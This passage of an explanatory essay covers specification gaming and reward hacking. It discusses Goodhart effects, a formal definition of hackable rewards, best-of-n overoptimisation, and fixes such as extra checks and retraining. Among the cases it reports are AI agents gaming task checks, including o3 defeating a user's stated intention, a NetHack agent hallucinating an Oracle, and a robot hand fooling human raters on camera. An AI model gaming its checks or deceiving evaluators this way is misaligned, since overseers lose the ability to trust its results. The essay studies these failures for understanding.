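How much harm this does depends on the size of the rarest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a simulation that selected the highest-scoring option from a set of between 1 and 65,536, where each score was the option's true value plus a random error. When the errors followed a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the selected option's true value kept rising as the number of options grew. With heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, a larger search can select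 options that score well because of their errors and have true values no better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result by a different method, and finds that with some heavy-tailed errors a higher score can even go with a worse outcome.

More search doesn't always make the outcome worse. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers generated many small decision problems with random pairs of true and proxy rewards (the proxy is the reward the program actually optimises). In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder. That figure isn't an estimate for commercial models, whose rewards aren't random, but it shows that a mismatched reward often leads to no such drop.

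### Hackability

The arithmetic assumes that there is a bad option to find. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a reward leaves room for one. They call a complete plan of action a policy, written π, and write *J*(π) for the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the expected reward under one function and lower it under the other. In symbols, rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂ are hackable relative to a set of policies Π, in a given environment, if there are policies π and π′ in Π such that:

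*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is one point for each clean room. Suppose the robot has three policies to choose from and the owner considers two proxies:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy counting only the attic | Proxy counting the attic and bedroom |
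|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic gains a point on the proxy but lowers the owner's true reward by one. The other proxy ignores the kitchen but is unhackable here, because no switch raises it while lowering the true reward.

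The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random between policies in the table. Suppose it cleans all three rooms with probability 0.4 and only the attic otherwise. Its expected proxy reward is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, more than the 1 it would get for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. But its expected true reward is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 for the bedroom and kitchen. Switching to the random policy therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

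Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a program can randomise freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. But for any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy exists.

Under this definition, the sprinkler's failure isn't hacking, because hacking requires a switch between two policies and the sprinkler's controller has only one. The rule still caused harm, which is a good formal reason for separating the two failures.

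Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. A pair of policies counts even if no realistic search would find them, and a tiny loss counts the same as a disastrous one. They also cite earlier tests in which researchers deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings, and training exploited them in five.

### Is learning the dividing line?

The definition of hackability does not require a program to learn. This supports a third position, that the main divide is between programs that search and programs that don't, and that learning adds further problems.

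The maze controller and Kali already showed that a search can produce loopholes without learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes a closer comparison, using a language model and a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. One method trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, left the language model unchanged, generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest score. A separate reward model provided the scores that were treated as correct.

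With best-of-n, the true score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The true score rises until *d* reaches α/2β, then falls, returning to its starting value at α/β. Reinforcement learning had to move the model further to raise or lower the true score by the same amount, but the relationship between the proxy score and the true score was similar. The comparison still involves some learning, because trained models produced both the answers and the scores.

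*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and reports similar exploits under quite different methods. An evolutionary search had found a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. A humanoid trained by reinforcement learning later moved on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. In 2002 an evolutionary search meant to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The score was based on only two milliseconds of output, and the radio signals were steady for that long.

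Like the earlier collections, these stories can't show how often each method goes wrong, but they make it hard to argue that specification gaming needs a learned model.

The line between search and no search isn't always clear. A trained network usually stops changing once people start using it, and may then do no search. The vase robot and the CoinRun agent did harm, or at least failed, by carrying on with what they had learned. Their training involved search, but that search didn't find the vase or the moved coin. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues draw a related distinction between exploits that a model learns during training and gaming that appears when people use it.

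### What learning adds

Goal misgeneralisation is the clearest example of a failure that learned models add, because the agent pursues a goal that nobody wrote. When the sprinkler went wrong, by contrast, its owner could find the written rule that caused the problem.

With learned rewards, even the specification may be hard to read. Dharna and colleagues describe a language model that an OpenAI team trained to write positive text, with a reward model scoring how positive the text was. The language model began steering every story towards a wedding party. At least once, it ended a story partway through and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Nobody had written a rule in favour of weddings. Paul Christiano, whose team ran the experiment, suggested that the reward model was more confident that weddings were happy than that other events were.

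Looking at the output may not help either. CycleGAN, an image program, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then reconstruct the photographs from the maps. It reconstructed details that the maps didn't appear to contain, such as black dots on a white roof that was plain grey on the map, because it had encoded them in the maps as variations too faint for people to see.

Learning can also let a program use facts flexibly, an ability McCarthy thought rule-based programs lacked. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, he argued that if-then rules are a poor way to store facts because a rule ties a fact to a single procedure. Someone who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one or explain one. Language models can also use a fact in many ways, and some can describe what their users want.

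Missing knowledge is not the whole problem, because o3 could state the user's intention and still defeat it. Knowledge can also make a search better at finding loopholes. Researchers used a language model's judgements about progress to guide an agent through NetHack, a dungeon game, where its task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent passed the task's check 40 per cent of the time by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes monsters change their appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program checking the task counted it. Earlier agents had not found this trick.

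The qualification problem explains why there is a gap between what was specified and what was intended, but it can't explain why a program that has identified the gap would use it. This is probably the best argument against treating the two failures as one.

### Amending the rule

The two failures also respond differently to repair. When Airbus changed the braking logic after the Warsaw crash, the weather didn't change in response to the new rule. An amendment can still create a new gap by accident, as the British payday rule did for some claimants.

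Agents adapt during training. Researchers taught two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world without boundaries, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the play area and penalised agents for leaving it. The hiders later learned to push ramps out through the boundary at a corner so the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers learned to stand on boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter.

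Wang and Huang compare this pattern to whack-a-mole and expect it to get worse as agents get more tools, because people must check how the tools work together as well as how each one works alone. If a tenth of all pairs of tools interact, 10 tools give at least 14.5 aspects to check and 100 tools give 595. One check for each tool would cover at most 69 per cent of the aspects with 10 tools and 17 per cent with 100. This assumes that every interaction needs its own check, which may be too pessimistic if one good test can cover many of them.

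Some patches do work. An agent playing Pokémon earned reward for seeing new screens, so it stayed in front of animated flowers and water. Its designer raised the amount by which a screen had to differ before it counted as new, and the agent began to explore. This worked because it removed the reward for all the small animations at once.

One kind of bonus provably doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues published this result in 1999, and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates it. The designer gives each state *s* a value φ(*s*), and moving from *s* to *s*′ earns a bonus of γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*), where γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, a boat that moves from a state worth 5 to one worth 8 gains 3 points and loses them when it returns, so circling in the lagoon would earn no bonus. But the guarantee covers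 only the bonus, so a loophole in the main reward can remain.

### Checks, overrides and retraining

A second sensor is a good remedy for a false reading. Boeing's revised MCAS compares two vanes, and a broken vane does not tend to match the other one. If two checks each independently miss one bad option in 1,000, one in a million gets past both. A search over 5,000 options would then find such an option about 0.5 per cent of the time, but a search over five million would find one 99.3 per cent of the time. The second check makes such options 1,000 times rarer, but whether that is enough depends on the size of the search.

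It helps if the program can't influence the information the check uses. In one experiment, a language model wrote programming puzzles and another model labelled the skills they required. The first model started adding comments that claimed skills the code didn't need, and the second copied the claims. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code.

A human override needs time and a person who recognises the problem, and the Warsaw pilots had little time and no override switch. With learned models, the problem can also be harder to recognise if human approval is their reward, because they can learn behaviour that only looks correct. One robot hand was trained to grasp objects while people judged it on video. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Adding visual cues for depth fixed that particular problem.

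People with the right knowledge can notice problems that a score doesn't measure. When a learned controller held plasma stable in a fusion reactor in Switzerland, physicists noticed that it was using coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine. They asked the researchers not to use the strategy again. The researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still controlled the plasma. Retraining was safe in this case because the controller could no longer take the harmful action. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

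Retraining without such a limit is less dependable. Dharna and colleagues argue that training against each exploit as people discover it can't reliably prevent the ones nobody has discovered. Their collection also includes a case from the building game Minecraft, where an agent learned to collect a reward by making an item appear briefly in its inventory without crafting it. Agents that had first learned from recordings of the opening minutes of human games didn't develop this habit, although the loophole was still open. They knew how to craft real tools, which led to larger rewards later, so the trick no longer scored highest.

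### People look for gaps too

Some fixed rules apply to people, who can change their behavior in response. Teachers whose pay depends on test results may teach to the test, and mechanics paid for each repair may recommend repairs that a car doesn't need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take both examples from the economics of contracts. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. Wang and Huang see the same pattern in reward hacking as in finance, where firms rearrange their business to escape each new regulation.

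When people can gain by finding gaps in a fixed rule, the rule can fail as if the program itself were searching for them. The trader prosecuted over the Flash Crash, for example, had his own program for misleading others. On this view, the question should be whether anyone or anything gains by finding a program's gaps, not only whether the program searches. Pricing rules and tax formulas are exposed to this kind of search, while a sprinkler in a private garden is fairly safe from it.

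This weakens the claim that situations that expose gaps in fixed rules arise only by chance, but it doesn't make the two failures identical. A mechanic who invents repairs can lose customers or end up in court, and the garage owner can ban him. The owner can also pay a fixed wage, which removes the reason to invent repairs but may also reduce the incentive to work hard. None of these measures would have helped at Warsaw, where the runway was wet and nobody was trying to get round the rule.
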